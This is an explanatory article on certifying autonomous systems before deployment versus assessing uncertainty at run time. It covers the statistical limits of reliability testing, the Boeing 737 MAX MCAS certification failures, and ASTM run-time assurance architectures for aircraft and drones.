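# Certifying autonomous systems before use, or sharing uncertainty assessment and replanning with people during operation

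## What is settled before deployment and what is left to operation

An autonomous system is a machine that makes its own decisions and acts on them without a person supervising or controlling each step. Aircraft, planetary rovers, drones, robots and driverless taxis all do this to some degree. Before one enters service, somebody has to judge it fit for use, based on a forecast of the situations it will meet. Such forecasts leave gaps, which designers can narrow before deployment by testing more situations or by keeping the system out of those they haven't tested. During operation, the machine, a person or both together must detect any remaining problems and change the plan.

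A robot delivering parcels along a town's pavements might reach a building site that is missing from its map. A fence blocks the pavement, a plywood ramp leads down into the road, and a worker is waving, possibly at the robot.

Decisions people made months earlier determine most of what the robot can do here. Design-time certification is approval before deployment, based on evidence that the system behaves acceptably in all the conditions the approval covers. Those conditions (places, weather, speeds, traffic) make up the operational design domain, which for this robot might be the pavements of one district, in daylight, at walking pace. The evidence comes from verification, which checks the system against its specification, and validation, which checks the specification against the real need. The building site is a problem because it may formally fall within the domain, as a pavement in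 daylight, yet resemble nothing in the tests.

Run time is the period when the system is operating rather than being designed or tested. The two functions that matter most then are uncertainty assessment and replanning. Uncertainty assessment means judging whether the system understands its situation well enough to go on. Replanning means changing the planned actions because the situation differs from what anyone expected. A robot that assesses uncertainty poorly might roll down a ramp into traffic, while one that assesses it well but cannot replan might stop at a fence and stay there for hours.

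People and machines can divide these two functions in several ways, and the division is known as the allocation. Four allocations cover most cases.

| Allocation | Who assesses the uncertainty | Who replans | If no person responds at the building site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | Machine | Machine | The robot picks another street and continues |
| Machine asks | Machine | Person, or both together | The robot waits at the fence |
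| Person watches and intervenes | Mainly the person | Person, by overriding the machine | The robot carries on with its own plan, good or bad |
| Person decides | Person | Person | The robot stays where it is |

The last column matters for safety because a distracted supervisor is dangerous under some allocations but not others. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) includes this distinction in its scale of autonomy. At "partial autonomy", the operator must monitor the system and be ready to step in immediately. At "conditional autonomy", the operator may look away but must answer a request, and at "high autonomy", the operator may leave the system alone in certain circumstances.

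Engineers, operators and regulators disagree about how much to settle before deployment, and their disagreement concerns cost, usable autonomy and accountability. Gathering evidence before deployment is expensive, but a human supervisor must be paid for as long as the system runs. Usable autonomy is how much of its capability a system may use in service without waiting for a person. A narrow operational design domain and frequent calls for help both reduce it, and people disagree about which reduces it more. Accountability means being able to trace a decision to a person or organisation that must answer for it. A certificate shows who vouched for the system beforehand, while a supervisor on duty can be named as responsible at the moment of the decision, even though they may have had no real chance to act.

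### Why testing cannot cover everything

Safety-critical industries have traditionally tried to settle nearly everything at design time. Sifakis (2018) notes in *System Design in the Era of IoT* that their standards require a product's trustworthiness to be fully established before it is sold, and bar later modification. Aircraft makers even buy and store enough microprocessors for an estimated 50 years of production, so that the certified hardware never changes. The reliability target for an aircraft is on the order of one failure in a billion hours, and Sifakis adds that multiplying a system's reliability by some factor may raise its development cost exponentially.

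Testing alone cannot demonstrate a figure like that. If a system fails at random, at a constant average rate of r failures per hour, the probability that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−rt). A tester who sees no failures in t hours can claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below r if a system with failure rate r would have had only a 5% chance of running that long without failing. Setting e^(−rt) = 0.05 gives t = ln 20 / r, or almost exactly 3/r hours.

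For a rate of one failure in a thousand hours, this means 3,000 hours, or about four months. For one in a billion hours, it means 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running in parallel would still need 340 years, and a single failure during the test would raise the requirement to about 4.7/r.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA's Langley Research Center made the classic case against trying to establish such numbers by testing. They calculated that a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten the wait to 114 years, but they noted that the price of such systems rarely allows more than ten.

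Butler and Finelli also looked at a shortcut in which programmers fix each bug as it appears, plot the falling failure rate, and extend the line to predict the reliability of the finished program. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to under 0.001 after the sixth. Extending that line, they calculated that the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of running time. They found an exception for slow systems that a tester can run much faster than real time, but flight controls do not qualify because they handle ten or more inputs a second.

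*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study from the American research institute RAND, applied the same reasoning to driverless cars, counting miles instead of hours and deaths instead of software failures. Human driving in the United States led to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the 3/r rule, a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

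That is the easier case because it assumes a perfect record. If the cars sometimes kill people, estimating their death rate to within 20% takes about 8.8 billion miles. Showing that they are 20% safer than human drivers takes 11 billion miles, or roughly 500 years for the same hundred cars. Tests based on more common events need far less driving: 3.9 million failure-free miles for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes. At the time, Google's fleet of 55 vehicles had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode since 2009.

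Ten years later, one fleet has driven that distance. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company that grew out of Google's project, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. In late October, the chief executive of its parent company, Alphabet, put Waymo's autonomous mileage above 300 million, according to the Chinese outlet 观点新媒体's *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026).

Waymo drove almost all of those miles carrying passengers, after it had decided to deploy the cars. It describes the statistics as "retrospective validation" and uses a safety case, a structured argument from many kinds of evidence, to decide beforehand whether the cars are ready. The total alone does not meet the 275-million-mile test, which also requires that there be no deaths. Waymo's published comparison puts deaths and serious injuries in one category and reports 95% fewer of these crashes than human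 drivers would have had over the same distance. This is strong evidence of safety, but only for particular conditions, because the human benchmark excludes freeways and comes from the cities where the taxis run. Other companies also cannot use this record as evidence for their own cars. Tesla announced 10 million robotaxi miles in December 2026, but *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* (Kothari, 2026) found it unclear whether the total included supervised driving.

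In a mailing-list discussion, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a researcher who reworked the RAND problem with colleagues reasonably objected that the arithmetic treats a car as if nothing were known about it except how far it has driven. Cars are built with many precautions, so the better question is how much a run of safe miles adds to the confidence that engineers had already earned. Even with this approach, strong claims remain hard to prove, because the final confidence still depends heavily on the initial confidence.

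Kalra and Paddock concluded that some uncertainty will remain however much testing is done before release, so regulation should be able to change as evidence comes in. Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) agree that assurance is "context-dependent and not once and for all" in *Assured Autonomy*, the record of a workshop series for academia, industry and government. Run-time assurance and certification that continues after deployment both allow for uncertainty that remains in service. In run-time assurance, a trusted monitor watches a less trusted function and can switch to a safe backup.

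### Why adding a person makes the test larger

If a machine cannot be tested in every situation, a person working beside it may well catch what the tests missed. But adding a person also makes testing a bigger job, because testers must then evaluate the person and machine together.

Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research organisation, wrote *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* for the US Department of Defense. They define a state as one combination of everything that can affect what the system does next: current inputs, the contents of memory, the mission and the available courses of action. An anti-lock brake compares a simple sensor reading with a threshold, so it has few states that matter and ordinary testing works. A system that models its surroundings, works out possible actions and selects among them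 has far too many states for anyone to list.

Thirty yes-or-no facts about the delivery robot and its surroundings, such as whether it is raining, the left camera is dirty or the battery is low, can combine in about a billion ways. Three facts about the supervisor multiply that total by eight: whether they are looking at the screen, whether they have read the last message, and whether they expect the robot to wait or to go. Counting the order and timing of events would raise the total further.

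Sampling does not solve the tester's problem as it does for an opinion pollster, who can question a thousand people because they come from a roughly known population. Nobody knows how often a robot will meet a fence, a ramp and a waving worker together, and Sparrow and colleagues expect the relevant distributions to be unknown for autonomous systems even without an adversary. This also weakens the 3/r rule, which holds only if the test hours resemble the hours in service.

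The number of states grows even faster when a system shares perception, reasoning and choice with people, partly because people respond to details that an engineer might regard as presentation. Sparrow and colleagues describe a 2012 experiment by Chen and Barnes in which participants guided a simulated convoy of robots with help from a planning program called RoboLeader. Some participants saw only that the program recommended a new route. A second group also saw the reason, such as dense fog, and a third saw both the reason and the time the information had arrived. The second group performed most efficiently, while the third was overloaded and relied too heavily on the program. Because one extra item on a display changed how well the team worked, testing a machine with one display shows little about how it will perform with another.

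The cause of a failure also becomes harder to find. Suppose a radar operator overlooks a threat. The radar may have missed it, the software may have misclassified it or decided that no alert was necessary, the alert may have taken an unhelpful form, or the operator may not have noticed. Some failures are the fault of neither the system nor the person. At the building site, the robot could safely back away, or it could safely stand still while the worker walks round behind it. Either plan is safe on its own, but together they cause an accident if the robot starts to reverse just as the supervisor waves the worker through.

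For these reasons, Sparrow and colleagues want designers to treat how people and the machine will work together as part of the design, and to experiment early with real operators or close substitutes. They also want testers to search for trouble spots, such as regions where a small change in input causes a large change in output, and to combine all the evidence into an argument that the system is dependable. The armed services already approve explosives in much the same way, because no one can run enough trials to observe a one-in-a-million accident rate. Topcu and colleagues warn that coordination between a system and its operator during handovers can itself introduce failures that affect safety. Designers who rely on an operator therefore still have to certify that the operator can do what the plan assumes with the display and time available.

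### What researchers on self-adaptive systems think

Researchers on self-adaptive systems have worked on the boundary between design time and run time for about two decades. These systems use a feedback loop to monitor themselves and their surroundings, analyse what has changed, plan a new configuration and carry it out. Hezavehi, Weyns and colleagues (2021) surveyed this research community for *Uncertainty in Self-Adaptive Systems*. They first emailed prominent researchers and a specialist mailing list, and analysed 53 responses. They then collected 51 questionnaires, mostly at three conferences in 2019 and a seminar in January 2020.

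The first questionnaire asked whether uncertainty "should be tamed at design-time or run-time". Of the 53 respondents, 52 answered both. Their reasons varied more, and 51 of them gave a usable one:

- 33 would prepare strategies at design time that deal with part of the uncertainty, then apply them during operation and handle the rest there.
- 5 said that uncertainty is present throughout a system's life.
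- 4 said that the right strategy depends on the type of uncertainty.
- 3 pointed to time and cost, since design cannot remove all uncertainty but leaving everything to run time is slow and expensive.
- 6 gave other, more specific arguments.

The second questionnaire asked whether such systems can deal only with changes that their designers anticipated. Fifteen respondents (29%) said yes, commonly arguing that a system cannot monitor for something nobody thought of. The other 36 (71%) thought that systems could cope with at least some unanticipated change, and many of them hoped machine learning would help. When asked what makes uncertainty difficult in safety-critical systems such as self-driving cars, 44 of the 51 selected the problem of providing assurances, more than chose any other option.

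An opinion survey of this kind can show what specialists believe and where they disagree, but not whether a system will cope with a surprise. The respondents were a convenience sample of researchers in a field whose premise is that machines should adapt during operation, so the 71% may well be higher than the figure a group of regulators or pilots would give. The near-unanimous answer of "both" leaves open how much to settle before deployment and who should handle the rest. On the second question, the answers lean heavily towards the machine. When Hezavehi and colleagues asked how a system might become aware of a change that nobody had anticipated, respondents suggested watching for drifting parameters, mismatches with the system's internal model and odd patterns in past data, and only one proposed that a person might notice.

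## The Boeing 737 MAX: a certificate that relied on pilots' reactions

In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed minutes after take-off, killing all 346 people aboard. On both flights, a false sensor reading caused an automatic function called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft in March 2017, partly because it assumed that pilots would recognise such a fault and correct it within seconds. The certificate, issued before the aircraft was in use, therefore depended on an uncertainty assessment that pilots would have to make in flight.

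### How the rules count a pilot's response

An aircraft maker begins with a functional hazard assessment. Its engineers ask what would happen if each function failed or acted at the wrong moment, and they classify the result by severity. The class determines how often the failure is allowed to occur. The figures below come from the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, guidance issued in 2024. Boeing worked under the 1988 version, which used the same four class names.

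| Class | Typical effect | Permitted average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or more work, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few serious or fatal injuries | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

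Another rule is that no single fault may cause a catastrophic failure, however unlikely that fault is, which leads designers to add a second sensor or a backup computer. Engineers cannot demonstrate the one-in-a-billion figure by testing, so they argue for it from the design and the known failure rates of its parts.

Engineers consider the pilots' expected response when they classify the severity of a fault. A fault that would destroy the aircraft if the crew ignored it may count as only "major" when the crew can be expected to deal with it. Under the 2024 guidance, the manufacturer must verify that the warnings appear, that crews will recognise them, and that crews can reasonably be expected to act in time. It may then treat the action as "satisfactorily accomplished". The FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of a crew error, so the analysis includes a failure rate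 for sensors but no error rate for pilots.

A made-up example shows how much an assumption about pilots' reactions can understate the risk. Suppose a sensor fails f times per flight hour, each failure destroys the aircraft unless the crew responds correctly, and crews fail to do so with probability p. The expected loss rate is f × p per flight hour. If the sensor fails once in 100,000 hours, meeting the target of one loss in a billion hours requires p to be no more than 1 in 10,000. If p is 1 in 100, losses are 100 times more frequent than the target allows.

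### What MCAS did

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to lift the nose when it was already high. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to improve handling in those conditions, because a wing stalls and loses lift when its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the air, is too steep. The MAX measured this angle with one sensor on each side of the fuselage.

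The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, described the original function in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). It worked as follows:

1. MCAS became active when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted.
2. It read the angle of attack from one sensor and compared it with a threshold that depended on speed.
3. If the reading was too high, it turned the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.
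4. Once the reading fell below the threshold, it turned the stabilizer back.
5. Pilots could interrupt it with the electric trim switches on their control wheels, but if the reading was still high five seconds later, it began again.

If a sensor is stuck at a high reading, the sequence never reaches step 4. After each correction by the pilot, the next nose-down movement begins only a few seconds later. To end the cycle, the crew had to use two cutout switches that disconnect the stabilizer's motor, then adjust the stabilizer by hand.

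*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) describes how Boeing expanded MCAS. Boeing first designed it to work only at higher speeds and to move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots disliked how the aircraft handled near a stall at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. Boeing had already put a version with tighter limits on a military tanker, the KC-46. That version used two sensors and moved the stabilizer only once per activation, and a pilot could override it by pulling back on the stick.

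On the MAX, MCAS alternated between the left and right sensors from flight to flight and never compared them. On the first accident flight they differed by about 20 degrees, so at least one was wrong. MCAS could change the aircraft's path but could not check whether its sensor data were correct. The pilots had to judge that themselves, and the *2018 035 PK LQP Final Report* (2019) from Indonesia's accident investigation agency, KNKT, notes that their manuals and training had not mentioned MCAS. A warning that the two sensors disagreed appeared only on aircraft with an optional indicator, which the first aircraft to crash did not have.

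### The class Boeing chose and the seconds it assumed

Boeing classed a false activation in normal flight as "major". It reasoned that pilots would notice the trim wheel turning, the flight path changing or the control column growing heavy, and could hold the aircraft level with the column or the trim switches. It also assumed they would treat a continuous movement as a "runaway stabilizer", a fault with a standard procedure. Boeing told the NTSB that it used these assumptions for flight controls on all its models.

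Accounts put the assumed response time at either three or four seconds. The Indian news site ThePrint reconciles the two figures by counting one second to recognise the failure and three more to react. In July 2015, Boeing recorded from its simulator work that pilots typically reacted in about four seconds, but that a reaction slower than ten seconds was catastrophic because the pilot could no longer stop the aircraft from gaining too much speed. Boeing repeated the finding in six updates to the record but never gave it to the FAA, according to the committee's timeline, quoted in the forum post *That timeline on page 100 is really something*.

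The simulator tests were also easier than the real fault. Boeing's engineers made the stabilizer move without simulating the sensor failure that would cause this. A false high reading from the sensor also shakes the captain's control column to warn of an imminent stall, and triggers messages that the two airspeed displays and the two altitude displays disagree, but the test pilots didn't have to deal with any of these effects.

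Investigators differ on how far the stabilizer moved in the tests. Boeing told the NTSB that the tests included movement to the full limit. According to the Anchorage Daily News article *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019), the Indonesian investigators found that Boeing had considered only three seconds of movement, or 0.81 degrees, and no repeated activations. Those figures imply a rate of 0.27 degrees a second, so the full 2.5 degrees would take just over nine seconds. A pilot who responded in three seconds would stop the movement about a third of the way through.

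### Three flights with the same fault

The fault first appeared on a Lion Air flight from Denpasar to Jakarta on 28 October 2018, and the crew landed safely. An engineer had told them about earlier problems with the aircraft, and KNKT thought this may have helped them. After several activations, the captain noticed the automatic trimming and used the cutout switches. He then restored power, but the problem returned almost at once, so he cut the power again for the rest of the flight. According to ThePrint, the crew took three minutes and 40 seconds to stop MCAS.

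The next morning, a different crew took off in the same aircraft as Lion Air flight 610. The control column shook from take-off, and MCAS activated once the flaps were retracted. The crew extended the flaps, which prevented MCAS from operating, but retracted them almost two minutes later. Over the next six minutes, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the captain countered each movement with the trim switches. Meanwhile, the first officer was reading a checklist for unreliable airspeed, and air traffic control was issuing new headings.

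Near the end, the captain handed control to the first officer without mentioning how much trimming the aircraft needed. MCAS moved the trim from 5.4 units to 3.4, and the first officer brought it back only to 3.6. As MCAS kept activating, the force on the column reached 103 pounds (46 kg), and the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people aboard. KNKT also found earlier difficulty with aircraft handling in the first officer's training records.

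Nine days after the crash, the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual that described the effects of a false reading and told pilots to leave the cutout switches off for the rest of the flight. On 10 March 2019, the left sensor's reading on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees above the right sensor's. MCAS moved the stabilizer for nine seconds, and the captain began to counter it about three seconds after it stopped. After a second activation, the crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them. The stabilizer was still trimmed nose-down, so they had to keep pulling on the column. About half a minute before impact, the motor apparently had power again, according to flight data, and MCAS moved the stabilizer one last time. All 157 people aboard died.

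| Evidence | Action timed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's assumption | Recognising the fault and responding | 4 seconds |
| Boeing's simulator, typical | Responding to the stabilizer movement alone | About 4 seconds |
| Boeing's simulator, slow | The same | Over 10 seconds, with a catastrophic result |
| Lion Air, 28 October | Stopping MCAS with the cutout switches | 3 minutes 40 seconds |
| Lion Air 610 | Countering with the trim switches | Up to 8 seconds; the crew never used the cutout switches |
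| Ethiopian 302 | Countering the first movement with the trim switches | About 12 seconds after it began |

These times cover different actions, so the gaps between them do not directly measure how slow the pilots were. When the column grows heavy, crews first pull on it, and AirInsight quotes the Indonesian findings that the longer delay before trimming was "understandable". The NTSB still concluded that the responses on all three flights, including the one that landed safely, did not match Boeing's assumptions.

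Between the two crashes, FAA analysts assumed that 99 crews in 100 would respond successfully within ten seconds, yet they still projected as many as 15 more fatal accidents over the model's service life if nobody corrected the fault, according to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019). The agency did not ground the aircraft at that point. A 99% success rate would be impressive for a person facing several alarms at once, but it is far too low when a large fleet depends on it.

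### Was the method wrong, or was it badly applied?

MCAS fits the "person watches and intervenes" way of dividing functions between people and machines. The lesson seems to be that certification relied on pilots to assess uncertainty without testing whether they could. Boeing had tested whether pilots could counter a moving stabilizer, but not whether they could work out what was happening amid the other warnings.

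The opposing reading is that Boeing and the FAA applied a sound method badly, and that more rigorous work before deployment would have caught the fault. The House committee's report, written by its Democratic staff, contains a good deal of evidence for this. In December 2015, a Boeing engineer asked in an email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Six months later, after a test pilot found MCAS undoing his trim inputs, another engineer asked what would happen if the sensor was faulty. A colleague incorrectly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. Someone else pointed out that a pilot fighting MCAS could end up badly out of trim, but did not consider this a safety matter. Participants in a review meeting decided that no redesign was necessary.

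The FAA also lacked a clear view of the system. Boeing presented MCAS as a modification of an existing trim function and did not update some of the certification documents after expanding MCAS. The certification process produced 88 "issue papers" about features of the MAX, but none was specifically about MCAS. An international review team, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, believed that such a paper would probably have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the surface that pilots move with the column. In January 2017, the FAA rejected one of the relevant safety analyses because it needed corrections, but simultaneously delegated approval of the corrected version to Boeing. This weakened accountability because the company seeking the certificate was now approving part of the evidence for it.

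Indonesian investigators found that a higher hazard class would have required a more rigorous analysis, which could have exposed the design problems (Los Angeles Times, *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash*, 2019). A separate panel of safety experts called the US certification process effective and opposed dismantling it (FreightWaves, *Experts' review defends FAA certification process that approved 737 MAX*).

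The record supports this reading for the sensor. If Boeing had classed a false activation as catastrophic, the single-failure rule would have prohibited the design, however fast pilots were expected to react. Boeing already knew how to build a more cautious version, as the KC-46 shows.

But Boeing might not have arrived at the higher class even if it had followed the existing rules more closely. An unfinished FAA review, which the House committee examined, found gaps in the information Boeing had supplied but no "noncompliances". According to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* (2020), the draft implied that the assumptions about reaction time were faulty. Indonesian investigators told victims' families that the assumptions had been consistent with industry guidelines but turned out to be incorrect, as The Jakarta Post reported in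 *Boeing jet design flaw led to Lion Air JT610 crash* (2019). The international team looked for research behind the FAA's figures for pilot reaction time and found none.

The method was also circular. Boeing classed the hazard as only major because it assumed that crews would cope. Under that classification, the rules required neither a second sensor nor the deeper analysis that might have shown that crews would not cope. More design-time work could have corrected this, but it would have had to include realistic tests of pilots as well as closer study of the machine.

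### What regulators changed

In September 2019, the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA:

- Two called for manufacturers to reconsider any safety assessment that assumed an immediate and correct response by pilots, taking every likely alert into account. One covered the MAX and the other covered all other large US-certified airliners. Where pilots might act differently, manufacturers should change the design, procedures or training.
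- One asked the FAA to alert foreign regulators.
- Two asked it to develop reliable methods for validating assumptions about pilots, then write them into its rules.
- Two asked for standards for cockpit tools that show pilots which action comes first when several alerts sound together, and then for a requirement to install them.

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* lists the act's main provisions, which include tighter control of work delegated to manufacturers, formal safety management systems at those companies, and updated FAA requirements on human factors in the cockpit.

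The FAA has carried out much of the organisational part. According to the FAA's *Certification Reform Efforts*, last updated in March 2025, applicants modifying a certified airliner must now disclose all known new systems and planned changes in a single document at the start. This should make regulators less likely to see only fragments of a function like MCAS. Independent experts review certification projects, and airline pilots with varying levels of experience take part in the evaluations that determine training requirements. Another panel of 24 experts studied Boeing's safety culture, and the FAA accepted all 53 of its recommendations. The FAA's *Safety Management Systems* (2024) extended the requirement for formal safety management to more companies.

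The FAA has made less complete progress on testing assumptions about pilots. It revised its hazard rules in *System Safety Assessments* (2024) and issued the current guidance with them. Manufacturers should now consider what happens if the crew performs an assumed action badly or not at all. If pilots cannot perform a necessary task satisfactorily, the manufacturer must change the task or the system. This answers part of the NTSB's criticism, but the guidance lets specialists judge most cases by review and says only that complex ones "may need" confirmation in a simulator or in flight.

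In *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines* (2025), Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, most of them at NASA, found that the industry still had no well-established guide to validating assumptions about how crews and aircraft interact. After the MAX accidents, regulators had asked committees at the standards body SAE to address the problem, and one subcommittee had begun drafting reports. The validation methods that the NTSB requested in 2019 were therefore still unfinished nearly six years later. The FAA's list of reforms does not mention the tools for ranking alerts.

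### What nobody yet knows about new ways of sharing the piloting

The same gap matters more for electric aircraft that take off and land vertically, which companies want to fly as air taxis over cities. Their designers plan for one pilot or none, with software between the pilot's controls and the rotors. According to *Congress Seeks to Streamline Advanced Air Mobility Certification* (Inman, Fischer and colleagues, 2026), Congress is considering a bipartisan bill to streamline certification of these aircraft.

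Neogi and colleagues point out that existing rules implicitly treat an aircraft as a tool used by a pilot who is responsible for it. Decades of experience with that arrangement give engineers some basis for predicting what a crew will do, although they can still be wrong, as they were with the MAX. If designers divide the work between pilot and aircraft differently, much of that experience no longer applies and they need new experiments. For example, an automatic hover mode might engage below a certain speed or bring the aircraft to a stop at a chosen point. Pilots could understand the situation differently in each version, and be more or less likely to intervene.

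Researchers know more about how pilots fail than about how they succeed. Neogi and colleagues cite a review of major incidents in which pilots averted a possible catastrophe. Equipment malfunctions were a threat in 55% of these incidents, and in over 45% of those cases no checklist or set procedure covered the malfunction. Investigators rarely document such successes in detail, so designers cannot tell which parts of a pilot's routine work make them possible. If designers give a machine a task because it performs better than the pilot, the pilot may lose information or practice that would have helped in an emergency.

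Assigning a person to monitor does not solve this. Researchers at Penn State simulated a day of drone deliveries with five electric vehicles and 60 flights, and gave one vehicle a degraded battery that would eventually leave it without enough energy to finish a trip. They varied who had which information and when the checks took place. Every form of monitoring added work, and none detected the problem perfectly. Busy people and machines tend to put off checks, and usually nobody notices because nothing goes wrong.

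Computer models of the whole team can help, but like the MAX simulator tests, they cover only the scenarios that engineers include. A group at Iowa State University found that a model's results cannot be trusted to show that a design is safe if engineers leave out a dangerous scenario. Neogi and colleagues warn against counting on a pilot to prevent an accident when the pilot would lack the time, awareness or skill to do so. For some failures of an eight-rotor aircraft, it is unclear whether a pilot could do anything.

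They do not expect research to find every hazard before these aircraft enter service. They propose first using the aircraft for work whose benefits might justify an unknown risk, such as fighting wildfires or bringing relief after hurricanes, and collecting data there that could reveal problems before they cause accidents.

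## Run-time assurance in aircraft: a certified monitor around an uncertified function

On the 737 MAX, pilots had to notice that an automatic function was misbehaving and stop it. Run-time assurance gives that job to a simple monitor and a simple backup. Engineers certify both before deployment, so the guarded function, such as an autopilot that learns from data, can remain uncertified.

According to Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues in *ASTM F3269*, engineers proposed this arrangement for control systems in 1998, and one of them later described it as "using simplicity to control complexity". The standards body ASTM International published a version for drones in 2017. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), may also suit some parts of crewed aircraft.

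### The five parts

ASTM calls the uncertified part the complex function. It can be any hardware or software that has not gone through aviation's usual approval process, such as a neural network, a car component with a long service record, or a product whose maker will not release the source code. Four other parts surround it.

| Part | Job | In a delivery drone | Must engineers assure it? |
|---|---|---|---|
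| Complex function | Flies the mission | A learned route planner | No |
| Input manager | Checks data before the monitor and backup use them | Compares satellite position with motion sensors | Yes |
| Safety monitor | Decides when a limit is too close | Compares distance to the boundary with a threshold | Yes |
| Switch | Connects exactly one source of commands to the aircraft | Passes on the planner's commands or the backup's | Yes |
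| Recovery function | Keeps the aircraft safe | Brakes and hovers | Yes |

The input manager rejects impossible values, such as a compass heading above 360 degrees. It also compares measurements with each other and with known models of how the aircraft behaves, a check that ASTM requires on all data and that MCAS did not make.

The monitor works with two limits. The outer limit marks the edge of safety, and if the aircraft crosses it, the whole arrangement has failed. The inner limit is the trigger threshold, where the monitor selects the recovery function. ASTM counts it as a success whether the recovery function brings the aircraft back and returns control to the complex function or keeps control for the rest of the flight.

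Nagarajan and colleagues, who helped revise the standard, explain that the four surrounding parts need the same level of assurance that the complex function would need on its own. For example, if a faulty autopilot could destroy the aircraft, its monitor must meet the requirements for a catastrophic hazard. The backup can be slower or clumsier than the function it replaces, but it must work everywhere that function operates.

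ASTM defines this last condition with sets. M is the set of situations in which engineers can show, before deployment, that at least one monitor will detect trouble. R is the set in which they can show that at least one backup will keep the aircraft safe. The system's coverage is M ∩ R, the situations that belong to both. If a drone's monitor needs daylight and its emergency landing needs open ground, the coverage is open ground in daylight, even if the planner also flies well over cities at night. To extend the coverage, the designer must add a monitor or a backup. Otherwise, ASTM requires the designer to keep the aircraft out of the uncovered situations. The monitor and backup therefore determine the operational design domain, and the designer is accountable for keeping the aircraft inside it.

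### A drone approaching a boundary

Suppose a drone flies straight towards the edge of its permitted area at v = 15 m/s. Its backup brakes at a = 5 m/s², and the monitor takes t = 0.2 s to detect the problem and switch. The drone needs v²/2a = 22.5 m to stop, and it covers another vt = 3 m before braking begins, so the monitor must act at least 25.5 m from the boundary. If the position reading can be wrong by e metres, the drone may be e metres closer to the boundary than it appears. The threshold is therefore

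v²/2a + vt + e.

With a position error of up to 3 m, the monitor has to act 28.5 m from the edge. On a square field 200 m across, a fixed threshold at that distance from every edge leaves the planner a square 143 m across, or 51% of the area. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a faster drone loses much more of the field.

| Top speed | Braking distance | Distance covered during the delay | Threshold, with 3 m position error | Share of the field left to the planner |
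|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 2.5 m | 1 m | 6.5 m | 87% |
| 10 m/s | 10 m | 2 m | 15 m | 72% |
| 15 m/s | 22.5 m | 3 m | 28.5 m | 51% |
| 20 m/s | 40 m | 4 m | 47 m | 28% |

A cautious braking assumption also reduces the space the planner can use. A designer who worries about tailwinds might assume that the drone can brake at only 2.5 m/s². At 15 m/s, this moves the threshold to 51 m and leaves the planner 24% of the field. But if the designer assumes 5 m/s² and a tailwind reduces the real braking to 4 m/s², the drone needs just over 31 m and crosses the boundary by 2.6 m, even with a perfect position reading.

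Designers can recover some of this usable autonomy by varying the threshold with the drone's speed and heading, so that the drone can fly close to a boundary when it is moving slowly or parallel to it. ASTM permits this but notes that a moving threshold may be imprecise and need its own safety margin. ASTM also asks designers to set an acceptable rate of false alarms, though it does not specify one, and to prevent "chattering", in which control switches rapidly between the two functions. If the planner's route still crossed the boundary, returning control to the planner as soon as the drone stopped would cause chattering. To prevent this, the designer could make the backup fly the drone well inside the boundary before the planner regains control.

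It also helps if the monitor's first response is milder than a full stop. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a demonstration by the aerospace company Collins in which a neural network used camera images to estimate how far a taxiing aircraft was from the centre line. Three monitors made the same estimate conventionally, using satellite positioning, inertial sensors and simple image processing, and the system relied on whichever of the three was most certain. The engineers deliberately trained the network badly, for instance on morning images alone, and then ran it at four in the afternoon. When the network erred, the monitor could slow the aircraft instead of halting it. Slowing shortened the stopping distance and gave both the network and the monitor time to improve their estimates, so the aircraft made fewer needless stops on the runway.

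### Ground collision avoidance on the F-16

F-16 fighters in service use a system of this kind, the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS), which pulls the aircraft up when a pilot is about to fly it into the ground. According to the US Air Force Research Laboratory's page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, such crashes account for 75% of F-16 deaths, and the system can prevent 98% of these crashes.

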